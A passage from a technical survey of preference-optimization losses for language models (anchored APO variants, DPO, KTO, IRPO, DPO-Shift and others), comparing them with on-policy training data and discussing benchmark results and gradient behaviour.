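Training on one pair after another left the student worse than before. Mixing all the pairs did about as well as an average single pair, so using more generators had no clear benefit here, unlike in most of Curci's tests. Merging separately trained adapters worked better. For search, most of the gain came from the separate training, whatever the merging method. Aligning the adapters before merging made more difference for reasoning. With the Search-R1 and Qwen pairs, the merged model checked its information 61% of the time and adapted its search 57% of the time, both more often than the student did before training.

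This is some of the better evidence that weak pairs can improve a stronger student, with gains of about seven points on both kinds of task. But merging doesn't filter out a harmful habit that several pairs share, and the researchers have no way to predict which adapters will combine well. They advise selecting pairs carefully before merging, which in practice means training an adapter on each pair and testing more than its benchmark score.

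## Should the loss raise or lower the preferred response?

Developers can change the loss instead of the data. DPO doesn't specify whether the chosen response should become more or less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore designed two anchored objectives, one for chosen responses that are better than what the model usually writes and one for worse ones.

### The two anchored losses

Both use the same implicit rewards as DPO, $\hat r_c$ for the chosen response and $\hat r_r$ for the rejected one:

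$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_c) + \sigma(\hat r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_c) - \sigma(\hat r_c - \hat r_r)$$

The APO-zero loss decreases when the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The APO-down loss decreases when the chosen response becomes less likely and when the gap between the two widens. The table shows how each loss handles the three movements that DPO doesn't distinguish.

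| Movement | Implicit rewards | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.127 | −0.440 | −0.258 |
| Both up | 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.127 | −0.302 | 0.043 |
| Both down | −1.0 and −3.0 | 0.127 | −0.222 | −0.612 |

APO-zero is lowest when the responses move in opposite directions, and APO-down is lowest when both fall.

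The gradients show how this happens during training. The slope of the sigmoid is $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 0.25 at zero and shrinks towards 0 on either side. APO-zero pushes the chosen response up with strength $\delta(\hat r_c)$ and the rejected one down with strength $\delta(\hat r_r)$. Under APO-down, the rejected response gets a downward push of $\delta(\hat r_c - \hat r_r)$, while the push on the chosen response is

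$$\delta(\hat r_c - \hat r_r) - \delta(\hat r_c)$$

At the start, both terms are 0.25 and cancel, so APO-down pushes only the rejected response. This opens a gap between the two implicit rewards, which causes the chosen response to start falling too. For example, if the rejected response's implicit reward has fallen to −2 while the chosen one's is still 0, the push on the chosen response is 0.105 − 0.250 = −0.145.

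| Implicit rewards | DPO: chosen, rejected | APO-zero: chosen, rejected | APO-down: chosen, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | +0.500, −0.500 | +0.250, −0.250 | 0, −0.250 |
| 0 and −2 | +0.119, −0.119 | +0.250, −0.105 | −0.145, −0.105 |
| −2 and −4 | +0.119, −0.119 | +0.105, −0.018 | 0, −0.105 |

In the last row, APO-down stops pushing the chosen response because that response's implicit reward has fallen by as much as the gap. If the reward fell further, the loss would push it back up. But the rejected response's reward is still falling, so the gap grows and the chosen response's reward can fall further too. APO-down therefore sets no fixed limit on how far the chosen response's reward can fall, but its pushes get weaker as the rewards move away from zero.

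These are only the direct pushes. As with DPO, neither loss determines which other responses gain the probability that the chosen one loses.

### Four datasets for one model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the two losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using four datasets they built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The last column shows the overlap between the two responses in a pair, measured as the number of tokens that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

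| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers by other models | Worse of the two | 18% |
| On-policy judge | Better of two answers by Llama | Worse of the two | 39% |
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% |

The off-policy dataset is the one in which about 80% of the chosen responses came from models that ranked below Llama.

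In CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), Llama answers a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo revises the answer to be clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying everything that needs no correction. For example, Llama counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrected the number and mostly kept the rest of the answer's structure. The two responses differ mainly in ways that affect quality, so the model has fewer incidental differences to learn from.

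A gain from CLAIR could come from the small differences within pairs or from GPT-4 Turbo being a better writer. In the Stronger Preferred dataset, GPT-4 Turbo also writes the chosen responses, but from scratch, which separates the two explanations.

The researchers trained Llama on each dataset with five objectives: both anchored losses, DPO, SFT on the chosen responses, and a paired version of KTO, another loss that pushes the chosen response up. Each run made 18 passes through the data. They tested the checkpoint from each pass on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45 on the June 2024 version and 40.5 on the August version. The table shows the average change over the 18 checkpoints, with the June result first.

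| Objective | Off-policy judge | On-policy judge | CLAIR | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | −1.99, +1.26 | +0.02, +2.19 | +2.93, +4.39 | −2.72, −12.02 |
| APO-down | +0.64, +3.52 | +1.60, +3.06 | −5.22, −3.61 | −12.51, +0.16 |
| DPO | −0.74, +2.85 | +0.56, +2.71 | −1.68, +2.77 | −6.94, −4.40 |
| Paired KTO | −2.89, +1.18 | −0.51, +1.13 | +0.79, +2.92 | −5.21, +0.50 |
| SFT | −1.63, +0.42 | −0.91, +2.55 | −0.91, +0.92 | +0.49, +2.73 |

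On the off-policy dataset, where the chosen responses were mostly weaker than the model's own, APO-down had the best average on both versions of the benchmark, followed by DPO. The three objectives that raise the likelihood of the chosen response did worse.

The order was very different on CLAIR. APO-zero's best checkpoint gained 7.65 points on the June version, closing 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. As expected, APO-down did harm by making good revisions less likely. Even its best checkpoint scored about a point below the untrained model on both versions.

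The Stronger Preferred results show that good chosen responses aren't enough for APO-zero. The dataset's chosen responses came from the same model as CLAIR's, yet APO-zero lost points and only SFT gained on both versions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between two answers written independently. The August scores for the two anchored losses on this dataset differ so much from the June scores that the two rows may have been swapped.

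When Llama was trained on its own responses, of the two anchored losses, APO-zero had the better best checkpoint but APO-down had the better average across checkpoints. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count this dataset as a success for APO-zero, reasoning that the better of two Llama answers is slightly better than its typical answer.

### How much the experiment can show

The evidence for APO-down on weaker responses is thin. Its average lead over DPO was 1.4 points in June and 0.7 in August, while scores typically varied by about a point between checkpoints of the same run. Each objective was run only once, and a different random seed could plausibly change the order. The June version also has only 988 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about three points, although comparisons on the same questions are somewhat more precise.

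It isn't clear that raising the likelihood of the weaker chosen responses did any harm. APO-zero lost two points on the June questions but gained more than one on the August questions. Only the ranking was fairly stable, with APO-down and DPO ahead of the others both times.

Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their test scores also inflates the result, because some will score well by luck. A developer who picks a checkpoint with one set of questions should measure it on another. With the best August checkpoint for each loss, APO-down gained 4.80 points on the off-policy data and APO-zero gained 4.65, so careful stopping could matter more than the choice of loss.

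The overall scores combine large gains and losses on individual benchmarks. The best APO-down checkpoint trained on the off-policy data gained 2.7 points overall on the June questions. It rose from 34.3 to 43.7 on trivia and from 50.2 to 64.9 on DROP, a reading benchmark, but fell from 43.7 to 36.8 on MMLU, which covers academic subjects. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO gained slightly more than APO-down, 2.9 points compared with 2.4.

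The likelihoods are better evidence for the mechanism. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, APO-zero always produced the highest implicit rewards and APO-down the lowest. DPO behaved like APO-zero for the first few steps and then like APO-down for the rest of training. This helps explain why DPO came close to APO-down on the weaker chosen responses, since DPO also usually lowers their likelihood.

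*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) reports a small, separate test of APO-zero and DPO on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model's win rate on the original AlpacaEval was 32.9% before training, 34.0% after APO-zero and 34.4% after DPO. The standard deviation was about 1.7 points, so these results don't show which loss is better.

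Real datasets also mix chosen responses that are better than the model's own with others that are worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, scoring the responses with a reward model beforehand and then choosing the loss for each pair. A developer could use APO-zero where the chosen response is better than the policy's own answer and APO-down where it isn't. How well this works would depend on how well the reward model ranks the policy's answers.

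### Losses that always support the chosen response

Most changes to DPO try to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. They do this in different ways, which matters when that response is weak.

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, originally learned from single responses labelled as desirable or undesirable, without pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues turned it into a loss for pairs:

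$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma(\hat r_c - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}) - \sigma(\beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \hat r_r)$$

Here KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It starts at zero, where the loss equals APO-zero minus 1. As the policy changes, KL grows, so the chosen response's implicit reward has to rise further to stay above it. The rejected response's reward may also become positive, as long as it stays below KL.

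D'Oosterlinck and colleagues object that whether a response is desirable depends on the model. An answer that would improve a weak model may be worse than what a strong one already writes, even though its label in the dataset is the same for both. The original, unpaired KTO also lowered the average June score by 2.70 points on the off-policy data and raised it by 1.47 on CLAIR.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets a soft floor instead. It adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

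$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_c - \hat r_r - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_c)\big)$$

Suppose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ is 5. If the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses are 0.5 and −1.5, there is no penalty and the loss is 0.127, the same as DPO's. If they are −1 and −3, the penalty is 5 and the loss is 3.05. The penalty doesn't require the chosen response to become much more likely, so it should be safer than KTO when that response is weak. But it discourages the model from replacing a weak response with a better one.

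The third approach adds an SFT term to the preference loss, as CPO does. This term keeps pushing up the chosen response's log-probability after the gradient of the preference loss has become small. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO part pushes it up with strength 0.05 at the start and 0.012 once the gap in implicit reward reaches 2. An SFT term with weight 1, averaged over a response of 100 tokens, pushes with strength 0.01 throughout. The two parts are therefore about equally strong at a gap of 2, and the SFT term increasingly dominates as the gap grows. If the SFT term sums over the tokens instead of averaging them, its strength is 1 and it dominates from the first step.

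All three methods make sense when the chosen responses are better than the policy's own. An SFT term improved DPO on translations where each chosen response was the best of three, and it stopped Llama and Gemma from losing their refusals. It can also help when the chosen response is a clumsy refusal from an old dataset, but when the chosen response is an old answer to an ordinary question, it trains the model to copy that answer's weaker writing.

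How much harm this does in practice is uncertain. The off-policy results for KTO and APO-zero suggest some harm, and SFT alone on weak responses clearly hurts. But Preference Delta Aggregation improved Qwen3-8B by using ORPO, a loss that contains an SFT term, on responses from weaker models. The SFT term's weight and the length of training probably determine whether the model gains more from the difference within each pair than it loses by imitating the chosen response. None of these experiments varied that weight on chosen responses known to be worse than the model's own.

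### Treating the chosen source as the better model

In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the source of the chosen responses generally outperforms the reference model. Their method therefore keeps the policy close to that source rather than to the reference model, which they argue may be a poor anchor because training is supposed to improve on it.

The developer usually can't compute the probabilities of the chosen and rejected sources, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. IRPO therefore trains a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. If the classifier gives a response the probability $d$ of being chosen, then $d/(1-d)$ estimates $\pi_c/\pi_r$. The loss uses this estimate to set the gap in log-probability separately for each pair, and it doesn't need a reference model. The best policy under Jang and colleagues' objective is

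$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The corresponding formula for DPO has $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in place of the ratio. With enough training, IRPO would therefore lose any advantage the model started with, as SFT does.

Suppose 55% of the chosen responses and 50% of the rejected ones are careful, the labels record only which source each response came from, and the model's own responses are careful 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is careful 83% of the time, a slight improvement, while the one that minimizes the IRPO loss is careful only 60% of the time, which is worse than the original model. A larger difference between the sources or a smaller $\beta$ could still take IRPO above 80%, so weak chosen responses don't impose a strict ceiling.

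Jang and colleagues tested IRPO in four settings, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two datasets and two versions of Mistral-7B. The table shows each method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after tuning.

| Loss | Llama, first dataset | Llama, second dataset | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 22.9 | 7.5 | 18.0 |
| DPO | 39.0 | 46.6 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| IRPO | 40.0 | 48.3 | 12.9 | 28.1 |
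| KTO | 31.0 | 32.0 | 12.3 | 24.4 |
| CPO | 28.1 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 25.1 |
| ORPO | 27.0 | 35.7 | 15.1 | 24.2 |

After correction for length, IRPO beat DPO by one to three points in three settings and lost by about two in the fourth. Without the correction, its lead was as large as 15.4 points, so part of its apparent advantage came from longer answers. KTO and the two losses with an SFT term didn't beat DPO in any setting. None of the settings was chosen to have preferred responses weaker than the model's own, where IRPO's main assumption would fail.

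### Limiting the change without choosing a direction

DPO-Shift makes a smaller change to DPO. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$, usually between 0.5 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_c - f\,\hat r_r)$$

With $f = 0.75$, the loss is 0.252 if the chosen and rejected responses have both fallen, to −1 and −3 respectively, but 0.180 if they have moved apart to 0.5 and −1.5. A smaller factor better preserves the likelihood of the chosen response but leaves a narrower gap between the two.

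Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model grades out of 10. Llama scored 6.51 with DPO and 6.12 with a factor of 0.5, while Qwen scored 6.88 and 6.15. Of the 16 settings they tried, including factors that changed during training, seven beat DPO for Llama and three for Qwen. The best scores were 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen. A little support for the chosen response may help, but with a lot, both models scored lower than they did with DPO.

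In another test, DPO-Shift beat DPO more consistently, but the judge saw the dataset's own answer and had to consider how close each response was to it. That would be the wrong test for a model that already writes better answers than the dataset contains.

A factor above 1 would favour lowering the chosen response, as APO-down does. When Yang and colleagues tried 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text. The formula suggests that this happened because the model can keep reducing the loss by making everything in the dataset less likely. For example, lowering both implicit rewards by 20 raises the quantity inside the sigmoid by 1, even though the gap between them doesn't change. APO-down is a safer way to lower the chosen response because its push on that response weakens as the response becomes less likely.

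Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO derives from a KL penalty. They replace it with a more general one, the average of $f(t)$ over responses from the reference model, where $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $f$ is now a function that the researchers choose. The resulting loss is

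$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_c) - \beta f'(t_r)\big)$$

For KL, $f(t) = t \log t$, and this reduces to DPO.

They prove that the same loss also follows from a less sensible objective that penalizes changes only to responses in the dataset. Suppose a response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it. If the penalty function $f$ has its minimum at some $t \le 1$, the best policy under this objective gives every response in the dataset at most $t$ times its original probability. For KL, $t = 1/e$, so both the chosen and rejected responses fall to 37% of their original probability or less. A displacement-resistant penalty has its minimum at 1 or above, which removes the incentive to lower these probabilities.

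The model meets the proof's condition when it can write something better than both responses in the pair, and it may then be desirable for the preferred response's probability to fall.

Pipano and colleagues' own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1. It compares the values of $\log t / t$ for the two responses. Halving the chosen response's probability lowers this value from 0 to −1.39, twice the change under DPO. Raising the probability increases the value only until the probability is about 2.7 times the original, after which the value falls. SquaredPO therefore tends to keep the chosen response near its starting probability and widen the gap mostly by lowering the rejected one. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance.

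### Likelihood and quality can move in opposite directions

Even when a loss moves the chosen response in the intended direction, the model's output doesn't necessarily improve. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested this with text-to-speech models that predict sound tokens. The chosen responses were human recordings or speech from a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS, and the rejected ones were the model's own speech. The table shows CosyVoice's word error rate, which measures how intelligible its speech was (lower is better).

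| Chosen speech | Loss | Word error rate | Change in chosen log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.87% | |
| Human recordings | DPO | 4.59% | −0.348 |
| Human recordings | APO-zero | 3.73% | +0.083 |
| Qwen3-TTS | DPO | 3.27% | −0.318 |
| Qwen3-TTS | APO-zero | 3.32% | +0.152 |

DPO made the chosen speech less likely by about the same amount in both cases, but it made CosyVoice worse with one source and better with the other. With human recordings, APO-zero made the chosen speech more likely under a second model, GPT-SoVITS, but the model's error rate rose from 9.5% to 11.8%.

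The recordings weren't clearly better than CosyVoice's own speech. They were slightly more intelligible but largely lost this advantage when the researchers converted them into CosyVoice's tokens, and the original recordings scored lower than CosyVoice's output on an automatic measure of quality. Vu and colleagues didn't test APO-down, which might seem the natural choice here. They found that APO-zero did better than DPO, which is some evidence against deciding whether to raise or lower the preferred response from overall quality alone.

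APO-zero was also much less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO. When Vu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 with the human recordings, DPO's error rate rose from 4.6% to 29.8%, while APO-zero's stayed at about 3.7%. An anchored loss may therefore be worth using for stability, even if choosing whether to raise or lower the preferred response doesn't itself help.

A stable chosen response doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities either. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) studied DPO with an SFT term on Qwen3.5-4B, using 549 preference pairs about financial filings. Most pairs contrasted a detailed answer with a shortened version that lacked numbers and dates, and the rest contrasted the right software tool with a wrong one.

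Over eight runs, the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed almost flat, and at least 96% of the gap between chosen and rejected rewards came from the rejected responses becoming less likely. By the end of training, the average token in a rejected response was more than a million times less likely than at the start, measured in the compressed format used for training. The gap was less than half as large when Yuan applied the same changes to the uncompressed model.

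| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Assign a question to one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

On the third task, the model most often picked a wrong category, but it also invented new ones in the right format, such as a label for a particular quarter's revenue. The SFT term kept the probability of the chosen responses from falling but didn't prevent this decline in performance. Yuan didn't run the same training without the term, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced the decline, increased it or had no effect.

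### Is anchoring worth it for weak pairs?

Plain DPO can improve a model using pairs whose chosen responses are weaker than the model's own, as the filtered UltraFeedback and Qwen 1.5B-over-0.5B experiments showed, so a loss that explicitly lowers the chosen response's probability isn't necessary for improvement. APO-down could still give larger or more reliable gains, but no one has compared it with DPO on those datasets. The best available comparison is the off-policy experiment on Llama, where APO-down's advantage was about a point.

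Broader comparisons give little reason to expect much from changing the loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of 20 versions of DPO, including the original, and tested the results on school mathematics problems. Over five runs per version, none beat the original by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of comparisons.

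| Loss | Average score | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | |

The corrected threshold was 0.0026. Five runs are too few to detect a four-point difference reliably at that threshold, and DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the test doesn't show that the losses are equally good. The two highest scores came from losses that support the chosen response, perhaps because a correct solution to a mathematics problem is usually worth making more likely. ORPO did no better than DPO on the open-ended requests in Jang and colleagues' tests.

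Hugging Face also used APO, an anchored objective, in the full training pipeline for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning nearly doubled the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with offline methods such as APO. The gain was in the mode without long reasoning, and Hugging Face had to penalize long answers to stop the model from reasoning at length anyway. At least for mathematics, training on fresh responses with automatically checked answers brought a much larger gain than most changes to a preference loss.

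Plain DPO is a reasonable starting point for a developer with old preference pairs, and APO-down is worth trying where the model's own answers are clearly better than the chosen ones. APO-zero, KTO and a heavy SFT term are more suitable where the chosen responses are still better than the model's, including refusals that the model should keep. None of these losses separates useful differences from incidental ones, which is why sycophancy also spread to the student under both versions of APO that Blank and colleagues tried.

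## Does training on the model's own outputs avoid the problem?

A developer with an old preference dataset can keep its prompts, have the current model write new responses, and have a judge rank them. If the judge is sound, this largely solves the problem of preferred responses being worse than what the model already writes, but it limits training to what the model can already write. Models that still write worse responses than those in the old dataset have sometimes learned more from the old responses than from their own.

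### The on-policy loop

Training on a model's own outputs repeats the same steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, picking tokens at random according to its probabilities so that the responses differ.
2. A judge, usually a reward model, scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO or a similar loss.
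5. The updated policy writes the next responses. It often becomes the new reference model as well.

In iterative DPO, each round covers the whole set of prompts. In online DPO, the policy writes new responses before every update.

The chosen response is the best of $n$ samples, so its quality depends on the model's average and on how much its responses vary. The table assumes a judge that makes no mistakes and a model whose response quality is normally distributed with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

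| Responses per prompt | Best, in standard deviations above average | Chosen | Rejected | Quality delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 9.17 | 8.83 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 9.31 | 8.69 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 9.43 | 8.57 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 9.53 | 8.47 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 9.70 | 8.30 | 1.41 |

Sampling more responses per prompt has diminishing returns. Going from 2 responses to 4 raises the chosen response's quality by 0.14, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by only 0.17. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* attributes the benefit of more samples mainly to better chosen responses. It cites an experiment in which using a random sample as the rejected response worked about as well as using the worst one.

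If training raises the model's average score to 9.2, the best of four responses rises to about 9.5 in the next round, while the chosen response in an old dataset still scores 8.

### Coverage

An old preference pair compares a response that scores 8 with one that scores 6, but the model's responses now score 9 and rarely resemble either. Because the data covers the model's current outputs poorly, DPO can affect them only indirectly.

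Poor coverage also affects individual tokens, because a model learns to predict each token from the text before it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish reaching a useful partial response from continuing well once there. If an old response opens with a sentence that the current model would almost never write, most of the training on that response covers how to continue text the model doesn't produce. In a fresh pair, every token follows text that the model has just written.

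For pairs made of two independent samples from the policy, the benefit has an exact form. Let $J$ be the probability that a judge prefers a response from the policy in training to one from a frozen copy of its current version. At the first update, all implicit rewards are zero, and the gradient of the average DPO loss works out to

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -2\beta\, \nabla J$$

The update therefore directly increases the chance that the judge will prefer the policy's responses to those of the current version. Old pairs only compare responses within the dataset, so a step that lowers the loss on them may not have this effect. The formula is also exact only for the first update, unless the developer refreshes both the responses and the reference model.

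### The first controlled comparisons

In 2024, two groups tested whether training on fresh responses from the model helps when all methods learn from the same preferences. One of them, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, also studied the effect of a negative gradient in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. A loss has a negative gradient if it lowers the probability of some responses, as DPO's does and SFT's doesn't.

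One set of experiments used an artificial task with ten-token responses and a 100-token vocabulary. The best responses were rare under the starting policy in one version of the task and among its most common in the other. For the same total number of samples, drawing small batches often from the latest policy worked better than drawing large batches rarely. Samples from older versions of the policy did much less harm when the best responses were already common.

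Language models rewarded for the length of their responses behaved similarly. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, PPO learned faster with batches of 64 samples than with batches of 256. When it favoured the average length in the data, the batch size hardly mattered. On AlpacaFarm, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fresher samples again led to higher rewards.

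The negative gradient also helped when good responses were rare under the starting model. Offline DPO beat imitation of the preferred responses in that case, and the two did about equally well when good responses were common. In the length experiments where good responses were rare, DPO on fresh pairs beat offline DPO, on-policy reinforcement learning and on-policy imitation.

A strong model with old data resembles the harder case, because the model rarely produces responses much better than its usual ones and the old data doesn't contain any.

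In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 770 million parameters on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. They used the same loss, IPO, throughout. They relabelled all the response pairs using an 11-billion-parameter preference model instead of human judges. They trained the offline policy directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to rank the policy's new responses.

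Online and offline training both improve a policy at first but make it worse if they go on too long, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. Online training generally did better at a given divergence, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets.

They then tested several explanations. One was that online training simply covered more responses, so they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This hardly improved on ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The order of the pairs mattered because, in the online run, the policy had trained on each pair while it was still likely to write such responses. Shuffling them only slightly did no harm.

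Better responses didn't close the gap either. Offline training brought only a slight improvement when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which was far better than the starting one. Similarly, Tülu got worse when trained on pairs of responses from two much larger Qwen models. Pairs with one response from the starting policy and one from a partly trained version worked better than pairs from two later versions. Apparently, at least one response in a pair needs to be close to what the policy writes.

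These experiments provide little evidence about weak preferred responses. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses in every pair, so the original responses were close in quality to the policy's own. The results show that even well-matched pairs become less useful during a single training run. The advantage of online training shrank only slowly in models with up to 11 billion parameters.

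### How fresh do the responses have to be?

Generating responses before every update is slow, so Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested semi-online DPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). This method refreshes the model that generates the responses only once every $s$ updates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and, in separate runs, on user requests scored by a reward model. GPT-4o judged the responses for the two chat benchmarks on the right.

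| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

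The offline run also used Llama's own responses, but Llama generated all of them before training began. On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates was enough to match online DPO. On user requests, the same interval made training unstable. That run had only 1,000 prompts, so the policy went through all of them in 32 updates and would have seen the same responses about three times before a refresh.

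Some of the gain on user requests may come from longer answers. The reward model tended to give long answers higher scores, and responses grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of the model to keep, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for it.

Training on the model's own fresh responses didn't protect abilities that the training tasks left out. Online DPO on user requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on user requests and math problems together gave scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

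Some recent open recipes, including those for Olmo 3 and Limite 1B, follow DPO with reinforcement learning on the policy's own outputs, so the DPO data doesn't have to be as fresh.

A fixed dataset can also go stale in a second way, because the policy learns some pairs sooner than others. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. They scored how useful each pair was after 50, 150 and 250 updates. If $p$ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the correct ranking, the score is

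$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon}$$

The numerator is the squared loss gradient, and the denominator is the curvature of the loss plus a small constant $\epsilon$. The correlation between the early and late rankings of the pairs fell below 0.5, so a selection of useful pairs made before training would soon be out of date.

Without $\epsilon$, the score simplifies to $(1-p)/p$, the odds that the policy assigns to the wrong ranking. A high score therefore marks pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, and some drift is inevitable as it learns them. The score does not measure whether the responses still resemble the policy's own.

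Wu, Cai and colleagues turn this into a method called SAGE, which periodically rescores part of the dataset and trains only on the highest-scoring pairs. The version used in training scores each response separately and divides the score by the response's length. On mathematics benchmarks, SAGE did better than training on all the pairs or on a random subset of the same size. It needs no new responses, which saves the compute of generating them. But a program can check the answers to mathematics problems, whereas in an old set of subjective preferences, many of the pairs a strong policy ranks most "wrongly" may be mislabeled.

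### When old responses still help

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the better source of responses depends on the model. Three models were each trained with two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own in each round. The preference model PairRM ranked both kinds. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

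| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Old | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Old | Old | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Old | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Old | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama, the strongest of the three models, always gained more from training on its own responses than on the old ones, and a second round of training on the old ones added almost nothing. Zephyr did best when trained on the old responses first and then on its own. Phi-2 always did better with the old responses, though no kind of training changed its score much.

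Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing between the policy's own responses and the old ones. For each prompt, the preference model compares two of the policy's responses with both responses in the old pair. If the policy wins more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on the policy's responses, and otherwise on the old ones. Before training, Llama won 62%, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round of training on the old responses, Zephyr won 66%, and its own responses had become more useful, as the test predicted.

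With two more models included, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, although the difference was less than a point in four of them. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr then won 58% of comparisons but still gained 3 points more from training on the old responses.

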